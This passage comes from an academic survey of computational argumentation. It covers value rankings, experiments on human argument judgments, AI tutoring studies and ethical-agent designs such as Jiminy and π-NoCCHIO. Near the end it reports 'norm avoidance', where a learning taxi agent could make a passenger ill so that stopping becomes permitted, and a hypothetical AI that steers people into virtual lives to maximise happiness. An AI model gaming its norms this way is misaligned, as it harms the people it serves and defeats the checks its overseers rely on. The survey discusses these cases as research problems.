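One solution is to divide the value into levels and rank each separately. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this in a version of the puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. They treat a serious setback to progress and a minor one as separate values with different ranks. A designer could likewise rank serious danger to life above property, and a tiny risk to life below it. This works if a few levels are enough, though people will dispute where one level ends and the next begins.

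Another solution is to use numbers. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, which also reports experiments with students, defines the strength of an argument X as a sum over all values v:

strength(X) = Σ (degree to which X promotes v × importance of v)

An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument is stronger than the attacker. Suppose life has an importance of 100 and property an importance of 1. In the original emergency, the argument for taking the insulin promotes life to degree 1, so its strength is 100. The argument from property rights has a strength of 1, so its attack fails. If the risk to life is only one in a million, the first argument's strength falls to 0.0001 and the attack succeeds. Both results seem right, but the numbers are as hard to justify as the base scores in DF-QuAD.

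### Arguments that promote several values

Oddly, if Carla has too little insulin, an audience that puts life first forbids Hal to take it, even if he pays, while an audience that puts property first allows it. This is partly because the framework assigns the argument from compensation only one value, property. For an audience that puts life first, that argument therefore cannot defeat the objection that Carla's life is in danger, even though paying her is partly meant to keep her alive.

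Labelling C with life as well as property matters most in Coleman's version, which leaves out D. Suppose Carla has too little insulin and the audience puts life first. If C promotes only property, its attack on F fails, so F defeats A and Hal is not allowed to take the insulin. If C also promotes life, it defeats F and Hal is allowed to take it. In Christie's version the extra label makes no difference, because D still defeats C.

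A designer can stay within the 2003 framework by splitting C into two arguments, one about Carla's property and one about her life. Others have changed the framework instead. *Preference-based argumentation: arguments supporting multiple values* generalises it to arguments with several values, and so does the paper that proposed the formula above. In its simpler variant, an attack fails only if the attacked argument promotes some value that the audience prefers to every value the attacker promotes. This rule compares only the highest values, so two lesser values can never together outweigh a greater one, as Peter's difficult youth and clean record did. The formula allows lesser values to do so because it adds values up.

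### How researchers represent values now

In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 articles. Many never define "value", but those that do mostly agree that values are abstract principles that guide behaviour. The most common representation is still a set of named values, often ranked, and the review lists 36 works that use it. Another 12 use functions that score how well a possible action or situation serves a value. Systems that consider several values often combine these scores and choose the action with the highest total.

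Four works leave the values out of the program. For example, one system allocates school places by rules about grades and disability. Its designers chose the rules to promote equality, but "equality" appears nowhere in the program. Parents could dispute whether their child has a disability, but they could not learn from the system why disability should count.

Some researchers reject a single complete ranking of values. *Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues et al., 2019) uses a partial ranking for values that have no common scale. In its example, officials who make water policy care about economic development, the environment and workers' well-being. Subsidising fertiliser helps the economy and the workers, while controlling its use protects the water. The program records only whether each value has reached a satisfactory level. A partial ranking avoids inventing an order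 among the values, but it settles fewer conflicts.

Morgan and Wyner found that the most commonly reported limitation was complexity, which may make these systems too slow for real environments. They also ask whether a ranking of values should stay the same in every situation. Someone may reasonably put privacy above safety when choosing a phone but do the reverse when boarding a plane.

### Whose ranking should govern?

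The formalism does not determine whose ranking of values a system should use. Atkinson and Bench-Capon show why this choice matters with the example of a government that wants to reduce road deaths. In a simplified version, speed cameras and driver education would each save lives, but the government needs only one of them, so the arguments for them attack each other. Cameras intrude on privacy, which demotes freedom, and education is expensive, which demotes the budget.

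| Ranking, highest first | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom | Cameras |
| Freedom, life, budget | Education |
| Life first, the others in either order | A tie between cameras and education |
| Life last, the others in either order | Neither |

The tie arises because both proposals promote life. There is nothing wrong with having two good ways to save lives, although Bench-Capon regards a cycle within a single value as a sign of flawed reasoning. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would break the tie in favour of education, because it saves lives without intruding on anyone's privacy.

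They also reply that the purpose of a discussion often determines whose ranking of values counts. In persuasion it is the listener's, because people accept only arguments that succeed on their own ranking. A campaigner who supports cameras because they save lives may have to tell a treasury official that cameras cost less than education. In deliberation, nobody can impose a ranking, and part of the task is to find one that everybody can accept. Perelman thought judges should be guided by the values that the legislature seeks to protect.

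This helps less if the participants cannot agree and somebody still has to decide. A program that combines the norms of several stakeholders needs another rule for such cases, and choosing that rule is a political decision.

People can also argue about the rankings. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon use a framework in which arguments can express preferences between other arguments. The claim "Life matters more than property" can then attack B's attack on A, and an opponent can attack that claim too. They show how to rewrite the result as an ordinary Dung framework, so a program can evaluate disputes about values with the same methods as any other dispute. But rival claims about the ranking can end in a stalemate, like the arguments about weight in the procession example, unless a further argument or a particular audience settles it.

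People who rank values the same way can still disagree about what promotes a value. For example, two residents who both put freedom first may disagree about whether a camera on a public road reduces it. In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) extend their scheme to record such differences.

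## Do the models match how people judge arguments, and do they help people think?

Advocates of argumentation systems often claim that people will understand these systems because people reason in the same way. The examples used to support the formal models are weak evidence for this because researchers chose them. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) point out in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* that someone can often find another example with the same structure in which the model's answer looks wrong. They proposed asking people outside the field instead.

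A model can be right about how people should judge arguments even if they don't judge them that way. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, note that people are very bad at reasoning about probabilities, yet few think we should give up probability theory because of this. How much a mismatch between the model and people's judgments matters also depends on the program's purpose. A program that tries to persuade people has to predict their reactions, but one that checks an official's reasoning is useful partly because it sometimes disagrees with the official.

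### Does a defended argument recover completely?

In the alibi case, the early statement defeated the doubt about the partner, and Dung's framework then accepted the testimony as if nobody had questioned it. Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people do the same. One of their six sets of arguments was:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
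- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Twenty people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai rated the conclusion of argument A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B and 5.2 after C. C therefore restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points that B had removed.

This looks like evidence for gradual semantics such as DF-QuAD, in which the testimony also recovered only partly. But Rahwan and colleagues also asked 18 other people how confident they were in B's conclusion, and C lowered their confidence only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. If the first group felt the same, they still thought B might be right, so it would have been odd for them to trust A completely.

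Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 130 people, of whom 103 finished. The average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after all three arguments, so the partial recovery is probably real. They also tested Rahwan and colleagues' suggestion that hearing one objection makes people start to consider others. If so, showing all three arguments at once should remove the effect, but a second group who saw them together averaged 5.12. A third group first read general rules, for example that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. Their ratings were higher before and after the objection, but the gap remained.

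Another explanation is that some participants saw a different set of attacks. "Someone changed the battery" and "nobody changed the battery" contradict each other, so a reader may think that B attacks C as well as C attacking B. Preferred semantics then accepts A only credulously, so we would expect a lower rating. The experiments therefore don't show whether people reject Dung's semantics or apply it to a different set of attacks.

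Rahwan and colleagues also tested a case like that of the two barmen, in which two arguments contradict each other but both attack a third. In their example, the first argument is that Cody cannot escape by flying because he does not fly. The objection is that he is a bird, and the two replies are that he is a rabbit and that he is a cat. Grounded semantics accepts nothing here, while preferred semantics sceptically accepts that Cody cannot escape by flying. The 47 participants were split between this structure and the simple one. Confidence in the first argument recovered about equally in both groups, whether or not people thought one reply was better than the other. This favours preferred semantics, though with so few people a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

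### Which semantics comes closest?

In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used larger frameworks. They also invented a setting so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Their 61 undergraduates had to find treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. In a typical argument, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure by the well. The study used twelve frameworks with 60 arguments in total, and each student judged six of the frameworks. The students saw a diagram of the attacks between arguments and marked each argument "accept", "undecided" or "reject". They then discussed their answers in small groups and answered again.

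The best predictors were grounded semantics and CF2, which treats cycles differently. Suppose the three witnesses who accuse each other in a circle also all accuse a fourth witness of lying, and the fourth accuses a fifth. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five undecided. CF2 lets the reasoner accept any one of the first three. Each choice rules out the fourth witness, so CF2 accepts the fifth.

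| Correct predictions | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 coherent students who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |

Students counted as "coherent" if more than 80 per cent of their answers followed rules that all the tested semantics share, such as rejecting an argument if they accepted one of its attackers. Random guessing would be correct about a third of the time.

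The high score for grounded semantics is partly due to the choice of frameworks. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so someone who ticked "undecided" every time would agree with it on 80 per cent of them. Cramer and Guillaume think that 22 of the coherent students used roughly this shortcut, while the other 27 worked harder and reasoned in a way closer to CF2.

The more encouraging result for designers is that 86.7 per cent of all answers were coherent. With a diagram and a short introduction, most students could follow how the acceptance of one argument depends on another. But the introduction included three worked examples and an instruction to trust an islander unless they had a good reason not to. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn the method quickly, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would use it unprompted.

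Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2 violates closure in ASPIC+, so a designer who adopted it to match these students' judgments could again end up with a program that accepts that John is married but not that he has a spouse. Few people would defend such a program, even if more of them agreed with its other conclusions.

People also bring their own knowledge to a dispute. Polberg and Hunter, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), found that this knowledge affected their participants' judgements, and they doubt that results from very short dialogues carry over to more complex ones. A program can take such knowledge into account only if users can add their own arguments.

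### Do people reason about values as the models do?

In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin report four experiments testing these frameworks with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. The first two, with 64 and 62 students, used the story of Hal and Carla, but replaced Hal with a woman called Martina. In Bench-Capon's framework, every audience accepts the argument that Martina need not pay for the insulin, because nothing attacks it. Only 1 per cent of the students in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second chose that argument as a winner.

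The second experiment suggests why. Bodanza and Freidin asked students whether an important argument was missing, and eleven gave objections to the claim that Martina need not pay or reasons why she must. Several pointed out that Carla might need the insulin herself. The framework did not contain these arguments, so the error came mainly from their absence rather than from the method of evaluation. Students in the first experiment also disagreed with Bench-Capon about values. He assigned the value of property to the compensation argument, but only one of the 64 students chose property alone.

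Bodanza and Freidin then built a framework from each student's own answers and checked whether it predicted which arguments the student accepted. They compared it with a simpler rule that ignores attacks and predicts that people accept any argument that promotes the value they prefer. In the first experiment, the framework was right 69.6 per cent of the time and the simpler rule 71.9 per cent, a difference too small to matter. In the second, the framework did better, at 69.4 per cent compared with 62.9 per cent.

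The third experiment was a harder test for the framework. Its 56 students read two arguments, which ran roughly as follows:

- A: The court should convict X, since the evidence proves that he committed the crime.
- B: But someone broke the law to obtain that evidence, so the court cannot rely on it against him.

B attacks A, but A does not attack B, and most students agreed with this. Under Bench-Capon's definitions, every audience should therefore accept B, and someone who values evidence above legality should also accept A. But 45 per cent accepted only A, 27 per cent accepted only B, and 14 per cent accepted both. In the crucial group of 27 students, who linked A to evidence and B to legality and did not rank legality higher, only six answered as the framework predicts.

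This result counts against both the model and the students. Once the model deletes the failed attack, an audience that puts evidence first accepts both that the court should convict X on the evidence and that it cannot rely on that evidence. The students were right to see a conflict between these claims, and Bodanza and Freidin suggest that a failed attack might be reversed instead of deleted. But a student who accepts only A, the argument for conviction, would convict someone on evidence that a court may have to disregard, so the students' answers are no reason to abandon the rule against illegal evidence.

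In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged a chain of three arguments twice, once with conviction at stake and once with acquittal. No student chose exactly the set of arguments that the framework predicted, although the wording may have encouraged them to pick only one argument. Even when Bodanza and Freidin counted any argument from the predicted set as a success, the framework was right only about 35 per cent of the time. The simple rule about preferred values was right in 77 per cent of cases in one group and 64 per cent in the other, which saw the two versions in the opposite order.

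About a fifth of the students also changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality between the two versions, more often in the accused's favour. The numbers are small, but they suggest that if designers ask users to rank their values only once, that ranking may not hold in every case.

### Does drawing arguments improve thinking?

People who do not reason like a formal model might still reason better after practising with something similar. In argument mapping, students draw a claim, the reasons for it and the objections to it as boxes joined by lines. The map resembles an argumentation framework with both support and attack relations, but no program calculates which arguments to accept.

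*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments from philosophy papers. Before and after the course, they answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Their scores improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of a control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). If the gains follow a normal distribution, the average seminar student improved more than about 76 per cent of the control group. Graders who did not know which group an essay came from also rated the seminar students' final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher, though with a wider interval (0.26 to 1.48).

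These are large effects for a single course, and the LSAT questions were not about the papers the students had mapped. But Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random, so those who chose the seminar may have been keener to improve. The seminar students also received individual feedback every week, which could explain part of the gain. In a better test, two randomly assigned groups would get the same texts and feedback, and only one would draw maps.

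### Answers or questions?

AI systems can now give an answer with reasons in seconds, which could easily remove the practice that made the seminar useful. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. One group used a GPT-4 chatbot that would solve a problem if asked. Another used a version that gave hints designed with teachers and was instructed to withhold the solution. During practice, the first group scored 48 per cent higher than students without AI, and the second 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the first group scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it. The hints largely prevented this loss but produced no clear gain.

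Ratings of how helpful the chatbot seemed during practice would not have shown the harm. Unlike most ethical and legal disputes, though, mathematics problems have agreed solutions.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some received an explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, some received the same information as a question, and others received no help. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups, even though the AI's explanations were always correct. The study measured performance with the AI present, so it does not show that people became better at reasoning alone.

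A third approach is to respond to the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had a program predict what the user would probably choose and explain why its own choice was different, in effect answering a counterargument the user had not yet stated. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved the decisions users later made without AI more than explanations that only justified the program's choice, and they did not make users' assisted decisions less accurate.

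Together, these studies favour assistance that leaves part of the reasoning to the user. None of them tested an argumentation framework, so they are better evidence for asking critical questions than for computing extensions. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose systems in which a physician could add a missing objection and see the recommendation change. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to evaluate such exchanges, including a way to tell whether correcting the program's arguments takes longer than working without the program.

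### Is argumentation a natural basis for human-centred AI?

Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022) make the most ambitious version of the claim in *Argumentation*, proposing that argumentation should be for human-centred AI what classical logic has been for computer science. They use "human-centred AI" to mean systems that work with people as companions or expert advisers and can explain themselves in terms their users understand. Their two main reasons are that psychologists have found that people use arguments to reach and justify conclusions, and that argumentation can reproduce most non-monotonic logics and, as a special case, classical logic.

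The second reason shows that argumentation is flexible, but not that it is natural, because a formalism that can express almost any kind of reasoning can also express kinds that nobody uses. The first reason relies largely on the work of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people argue mainly to defend positions they already have. If they are right, a system that argued as people naturally do would share this bias. The students who accepted whichever argument promoted their preferred value arguably behaved as Mercier and Sperber would expect.

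The experiments support a weaker claim, which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues take from earlier work by Prakken. A theory of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, such as reasons and objections, so that they can follow it without much difficulty, but its verdicts may differ from theirs. The treasure-island students could follow attacks and defences after a few minutes of instruction, and that level of understanding is probably enough for a user to find the step they dispute. Users may still disagree with the result, and designers still need to test whether users understand it.

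Dietz, Kakas and Michael had pointed out the missing evidence a year earlier in *Computational Argumentation and Cognition* (2021), where they ask how to design experiments in which people reveal the reasons they actually considered, without the set-up suggesting those reasons. Most of the experiments described here supplied the arguments in advance, and Cramer and Guillaume also supplied the attacks. When Bodanza and Freidin gave students space to add arguments, nearly a third wrote something there.

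## How have these methods been used to design ethical agents?

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor classified machines by the part ethics plays in their behaviour. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers have constrained it. A delivery robot whose motor cannot exceed walking pace cannot hit anyone at high speed, but it stores no reason for driving slowly that anyone could question. An explicit ethical agent uses a model of what is right to choose between actions, so it can also justify its choices. Moor also described ethical-impact agents, which make no ethical decisions but still change people's lives, like a program that recommends insurance policies based on biased data. His fourth type, the full ethical agent, would reason about ethics as well as a person does.

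Argumentation suits explicit agents because the arguments that produce a decision can also explain it. But designers can attach an argumentation system to a machine that does no ethical reasoning itself. The best-known design in the field allows for both approaches.

### The Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a software component, named after Pinocchio's conscience, Jiminy Cricket, that advises a device on what it ought to do. The component represents each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user or the legal authorities, by a set of norms that a knowledge engineer collects in advance. It also takes as input the facts the device has detected and the actions the device can take. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and a fixed ranking that would always put the law above the user or the user above the law.

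There are three kinds of norms: regulative norms, which impose obligations; constitutive norms, which define what counts as what; and permissive norms, which state exceptions. When arguments conflict, both facts and permissions defeat obligations. Two conflicting obligations start out equal.

The main example is a smart speaker that stores recordings of its users and finds signs of an event that could cost many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders' norms produce five arguments about what the speaker should do:

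| Argument | Source of the norms | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Law: the manufacturer made the speaker, so it should comply with the law | Legal authorities | Privacy |
| Privacy: the speaker collects user data, so it should protect its users' privacy | User | Law, Report, Collect |
| Report: there is a grave danger, so the speaker should tell the authorities | User | none |
| Collect: there is a grave danger, so the speaker should collect data without permission | Manufacturer | Law, Privacy, GDPR |
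| GDPR: a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally, so the speaker should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | Manufacturer and legal authorities | Collect |

Jiminy looks for an agreement at four levels, and can stop at the first one without a conflict between obligations:

1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately. The legal authorities support Law and the manufacturer supports Collect. The user supports only Privacy, which defeats Report. Each of these three conflicts with the other two.
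2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework. There are now two preferred extensions, one with Collect and Report and the other with Privacy.
3. It pools the norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. This creates the GDPR argument, and there are now three preferred extensions: Law, Report and GDPR; Collect and Report; Privacy and GDPR.
4. It applies its own rules about whose norms take priority. If a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a grave danger, the law also outranks the user. Law therefore defeats Privacy and Collect, and with Privacy out, Report is in.

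The speaker should comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR. Jiminy can explain this by tracing the attacks. It accepts Report because only Privacy attacks it, and it rejects Privacy because Law defeats it.

However, this result depends on a questionable stipulation by Liao and colleagues that complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy, even though the law in question includes a data protection regulation. If a designer removed only this conflict, Law and GDPR would still be in at the fourth level and Collect would still be out, but nothing would defeat Privacy. Privacy would therefore be in and Report out, so the speaker would not report the threat.

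Pooling the norms made matters worse here, but it can also help. In a variation, the legal authorities replace the GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy, which applies to companies doing business legally in Norway. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company is one of these. Because permissions defeat obligations, there is a single extension at the third level, and Jiminy can conclude without ranking the stakeholders that the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

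Sometimes even the fourth level leaves a conflict unresolved. One option Liao and colleagues give is to leave the device's choice unrestricted, but this would remove the safeguard in the cases where the stakeholders disagree most. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest starting at the first level and working upwards until time runs out.

An earlier version resolved conflicts by ranking values instead of stakeholders. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. Under the family's norms, the parents should deal with it. The manufacturer's norms protect its customers' privacy, and the legal norms require a call to the police. With legality ranked highest, one method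 of comparing sets of values selects the call to the police. Another method, which compares the lowest value in each set, produces a tie because both sides also appeal to health, the lowest value of all. If privacy ranked above legality, the first method would leave the matter to the parents.

In Moor's terms, a device that simply obeys Jiminy is an implicit ethical agent, because the ethical reasoning takes place outside the part that plans its actions. Jiminy can also advise an explicit ethical agent, whose own ethical views then count as those of an additional stakeholder. The evidence for the design is worked examples and proofs, including a proof that the facts and obligations in an extension never contradict each other.

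### The Value Driven Agent

Jiminy's norms have to be written out in full. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson instead had a program learn an ethical preference from examples. Their Value Driven Agent is a robot that assists an elderly person. The original could not explain its decisions, so *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) recast them as arguments.

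The robot's input is ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. It has six possible actions and seven duties, including avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. A program derived a decision tree from an ethicist's examples. The tree scores how far each action would satisfy (positive) or violate (negative) each duty in the current situation.

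Suppose it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and its battery is full. The scores are as follows, leaving out two duties on which every action scores 0:

| Action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Stay ready for use | Honour commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her that it will notify an overseer | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Notify the overseer | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
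| Go back to waiting for tasks | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind her again | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The robot then compares the actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses. A learning program derived the principle from ethicists' judgments of pairs of actions, in cases where they agreed on the answer. Each clause sets minimum differences between two actions. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does at least 1 point better on avoiding harm and at most 2 points worse on doing good, and stays within limits for the other duties. Compared with going back to waiting, warning the patient is 2 points better on avoiding harm and 2 points worse on doing good, so it just qualifies. Under another clause, warning her is also preferable to notifying the overseer, because it intrudes less on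 her autonomy and is otherwise equal, so the robot warns her.

The argument version uses assumption-based argumentation. For each of the four actions that satisfy at least one duty, the program assumes that the action's consequences are acceptable and builds an argument for doing it. The learned clauses provide the counterarguments. For example, if warning is acceptable, the clause about autonomy implies that notifying is not. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it is accepted and the other three are rejected under any of Dung's semantics.

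The robot would have issued the warning without the arguments, but they let a nurse see which clause ruled out each alternative. She can see, for example, that the robot warned the patient instead of calling her because a warning respected the patient's autonomy more. She can then dispute the scores, which strongly affect the ranking. If going back to waiting had scored 2 for doing good instead of 1, no clause would rank it above or below warning the patient.

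Liao and colleagues also enable the robot to reason about whether its perceptions are correct, which the original robot could not do. Suppose its sensors report both that the battery is low and that it is fully charged. Under one rule, a low battery is not fully charged, and under another, a fully charged battery is not low, provided that it is working normally. If the robot also detects a fault in the battery, the second rule no longer applies, so the program accepts that the battery is low and rejects the other report.

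### A learner with a supervisor

Both designs need somebody to describe the relevant situations in advance. A reinforcement learning agent copes better with unexpected situations, because it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Its designer can penalise it for breaking a norm, but cannot tell from the penalty what the agent has learned, or which norm it will break when two conflict.

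Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines the two approaches. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, a group of advisers based on Jiminy supervises an agent as it learns to pursue its task. The norms again come from stakeholders, and the advisers use arguments to decide whether a norm applies in each situation. One norm in the thesis forbids stopping on the road. A designer might add that a passenger's illness suspends this norm, and that the norm applies again if there is a safe lay-by just ahead. These two additions have the same structure as the partner and the early statement in the alibi case.

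Alcaraz considers writing such exceptions by hand a serious limit on the method, so he adds an algorithm that extracts arguments and the attacks between them from data. He tested the supervised agent in several versions of a simulated taxi task, measuring its reward and violations during training, and tested the extraction algorithm separately on a range of datasets. These experiments test the method empirically, unlike the worked examples for Jiminy, but a simulated taxi can fail in far fewer ways than a taxi in real traffic.

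### Deciding together through dialogue

In these three systems, people supply norms or judgments beforehand and the machine then decides alone. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* instead proposes that people and AI systems argue about difficult decisions together. The proposal is a response to the value alignment problem, which is how to ensure that powerful AI systems act according to human values.

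One proposal is for an AI system to infer people's values by observing what they do and asking them questions. Modgil objects that people often behave badly and are often unsure what is right, especially when a technology is new. When such questions arose about human embryos, the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and its work led to a law in 1990. Modgil wants "value deliberation" dialogues to play a similar role for AI. People would contribute their values, and the AI system its access to information and ability to look further ahead.

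Participants in such a dialogue can make a claim, give an argument, ask why, concede a point or withdraw one. The program keeps a public record of what they have asserted and labels each move as winning or losing by the same rules that label an argument in or out. A question counts as an attack on the claim it questions. Modgil imagines a future AI system that has to maximise human happiness and steers people into ever more virtual lives. A dialogue about this plan might begin as follows:

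1. The AI system claims that people should spend most of their social life online.
2. A person asks why.
3. The AI system argues that this would make them happier.
4. The person replies that a real friendship is worth having even if an artificial one would feel just as good.

Nobody has answered move 4, so it is winning and move 3 is losing. The question in move 2 therefore has no successful answer, so the claim in move 1 is losing. If the AI system counters move 4 and the person cannot think of a reply, every result reverses and the AI system's claim wins.

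The proposal guarantees that the winner is the side Dung's semantics would favour, given everything the participants have said, but only if they make every relevant argument that their shared statements support and the rules allow. People do not argue that thoroughly, and the system would have far more material to draw on than they would. Modgil also relies on evidence that people reason better in groups than alone, but he notes that this assumes they share an interest in finding the truth or the right decision. The value alignment problem concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and such systems might not share that interest.

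Modgil says the proposal needs further work. Most existing theory assumed reasoners with unlimited time and memory. The program must also handle unstated premises. Suppose someone argues that a newspaper should not publish a story about a former politician because he is no longer a public figure and the story is not in the public interest. A critic might reply, "But he is a UN envoy." The program cannot tell which premise this attacks, so it should prompt the first speaker to ask.

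Some tools already existed when Modgil wrote, including one that helped clinicians discuss whether a donated organ should go to a particular patient. Its designers found that Walton's general argument schemes gave doctors too little guidance and had to write medical versions. Since then, the University of Luxembourg has continued work on Jiminy under the names DJ4ME and Dialogue Jiminy. Vasileiou and colleagues point to prototypes that use language models to build the arguments, but write that these still work only in constrained settings. None of these tools yet supports the open-ended discussion of values that Modgil has in mind.

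### Who chooses the stakeholders and their norms?

The smart speaker also records visitors, but the example gives visitors no norms of their own. An ethical agent's designers decide who counts as a stakeholder, and they could leave out anyone whose views would be inconvenient. They also write Jiminy's priority rules, which determined the outcome in the example. Liao and colleagues assume that these rules are given.

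They reply that stakeholders can criticise each other's norms. A stakeholder also cannot gain priority by describing the situation in its own favour if another stakeholder's argument defeats that description. For example, if an emergency would give the manufacturer's norms priority, it would not be enough for the manufacturer to say there is one. This protects the stakeholders from each other but does not protect people outside the group. A regulator could require manufacturers to publish the list of stakeholders and let others apply to join it, as public inquiries often do with interested parties.

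### Can a machine turn what it perceives into the right arguments?

A smart speaker that overhears a plan for a bombing may be listening to terrorists or to a radio play. Jiminy's example assumes this question is already settled, because "the data indicates a critical danger" is one of the given facts. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute whether something counts as a threat, and say they treat it as a fact to keep the example short. Missing a real danger is just as serious, because Jiminy only begins to reason if the facts match the condition of some norm, so a danger that the sensors fail to recognise may never lead to an argument.

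Argumentation can handle part of this problem. In the smart home, the teenager can argue that smoking marijuana for medical reasons is not illegal behaviour, and an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats this argument. The care robot handles its contradictory battery readings in a similar way. In both cases, though, the designers had foreseen the doubt and written a rule for it. Alcaraz's algorithm could reduce the work of writing rules by learning arguments from data. However, the data must already describe each case by a set of attributes, so something else has to recognise the smoke, the voice or the refusal.

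### Is a justified choice also a right one?

An agent can have a valid argument for everything it does and still behave badly. While developing π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz found a form of this that he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent may learn to get around a norm by making it inapplicable. For instance, if a taxi is allowed to stop on the road when a passenger is ill, a taxi that would gain from stopping could drive roughly enough to make the passenger ill. It could then justify stopping while satisfying every norm in the system.

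The same question applies to the ethicists whose judgments were used to train the Value Driven Agent. The agent's principle agrees with all of those judgments because the learning program continues until it does. This agreement shows that the robot has learned what the ethicists thought about the training cases, but not that they were right or that the principle gives good answers in cases they never considered. Using only cases on which the ethicists agreed makes errors less likely in those cases, but leaves out the difficult ones for which a robot most needs guidance.

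Defenders can reply that no method guarantees right action, and that people who justify their choices also make mistakes. An explicit justification at least helps people find the mistake. Someone who reads that the speaker ignored privacy because the law defeats it can ask why the two should conflict, and then correct the entry. Vasileiou and colleagues make the human partner responsible for recognising when a formally valid conclusion is ethically unacceptable. This is a good reply if a competent person reads the justification before the machine acts. But the speaker cannot take back a call to the police, and norm avoidance is hard to spot in the justification for a single decision. Alcaraz therefore also tests ways to discourage norm avoidance during training.

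### How much has anyone tested?

The smart speaker has six norms, and the care robot has ten perceptions. Real households would produce many more norms. Each of Jiminy's levels also adds arguments or attacks, which can increase the number of candidate extensions exponentially. None of the work described here shows that a family could state its norms accurately or would accept the resulting recommendation.

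Proofs partly make up for this. The proof that Jiminy never accepts two contradictory obligations in the same extension covers every possible set of norms, which even an experiment with a thousand households could not do. Small examples can also reveal faults, as the conflict between law and privacy does. But a proof of consistency does not show whether users will understand the explanations or whether the sensors will supply the right facts. A useful next step would be to collect norms from real families, manufacturers and lawyers, run Jiminy on incidents that none of them had seen, and ask each group whether it could accept the recommendations and the reasons for them. Some of the incidents should require no action, because users would soon stop trusting a speaker that reports harmless conversations.

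## How do the models represent legal reasoning with rules and precedents?

Courts have settled conflicts between norms for centuries, and they publish their reasons. Researchers can therefore compare a model of legal reasoning with what judges wrote, but they cannot yet make a similar comparison for a smart speaker.

The Dutch Supreme Court's 1967 decision on the sign "The Netherlands disarm", in which freedom of speech prevailed over a landscape regulation, does not fit the subsumption model. A judge who only applied rules to facts would be "the mouth of the law", in Montesquieu's phrase. *Artificial Intelligence as Law* uses the decision to illustrate four difficulties for the model, which Edwina Rissland, a pioneer of AI and law, listed in 1988:

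- Rules guide legal reasoning but do not govern it. The regulation and the constitution pointed in opposite directions, and the judges had to decide which prevailed.
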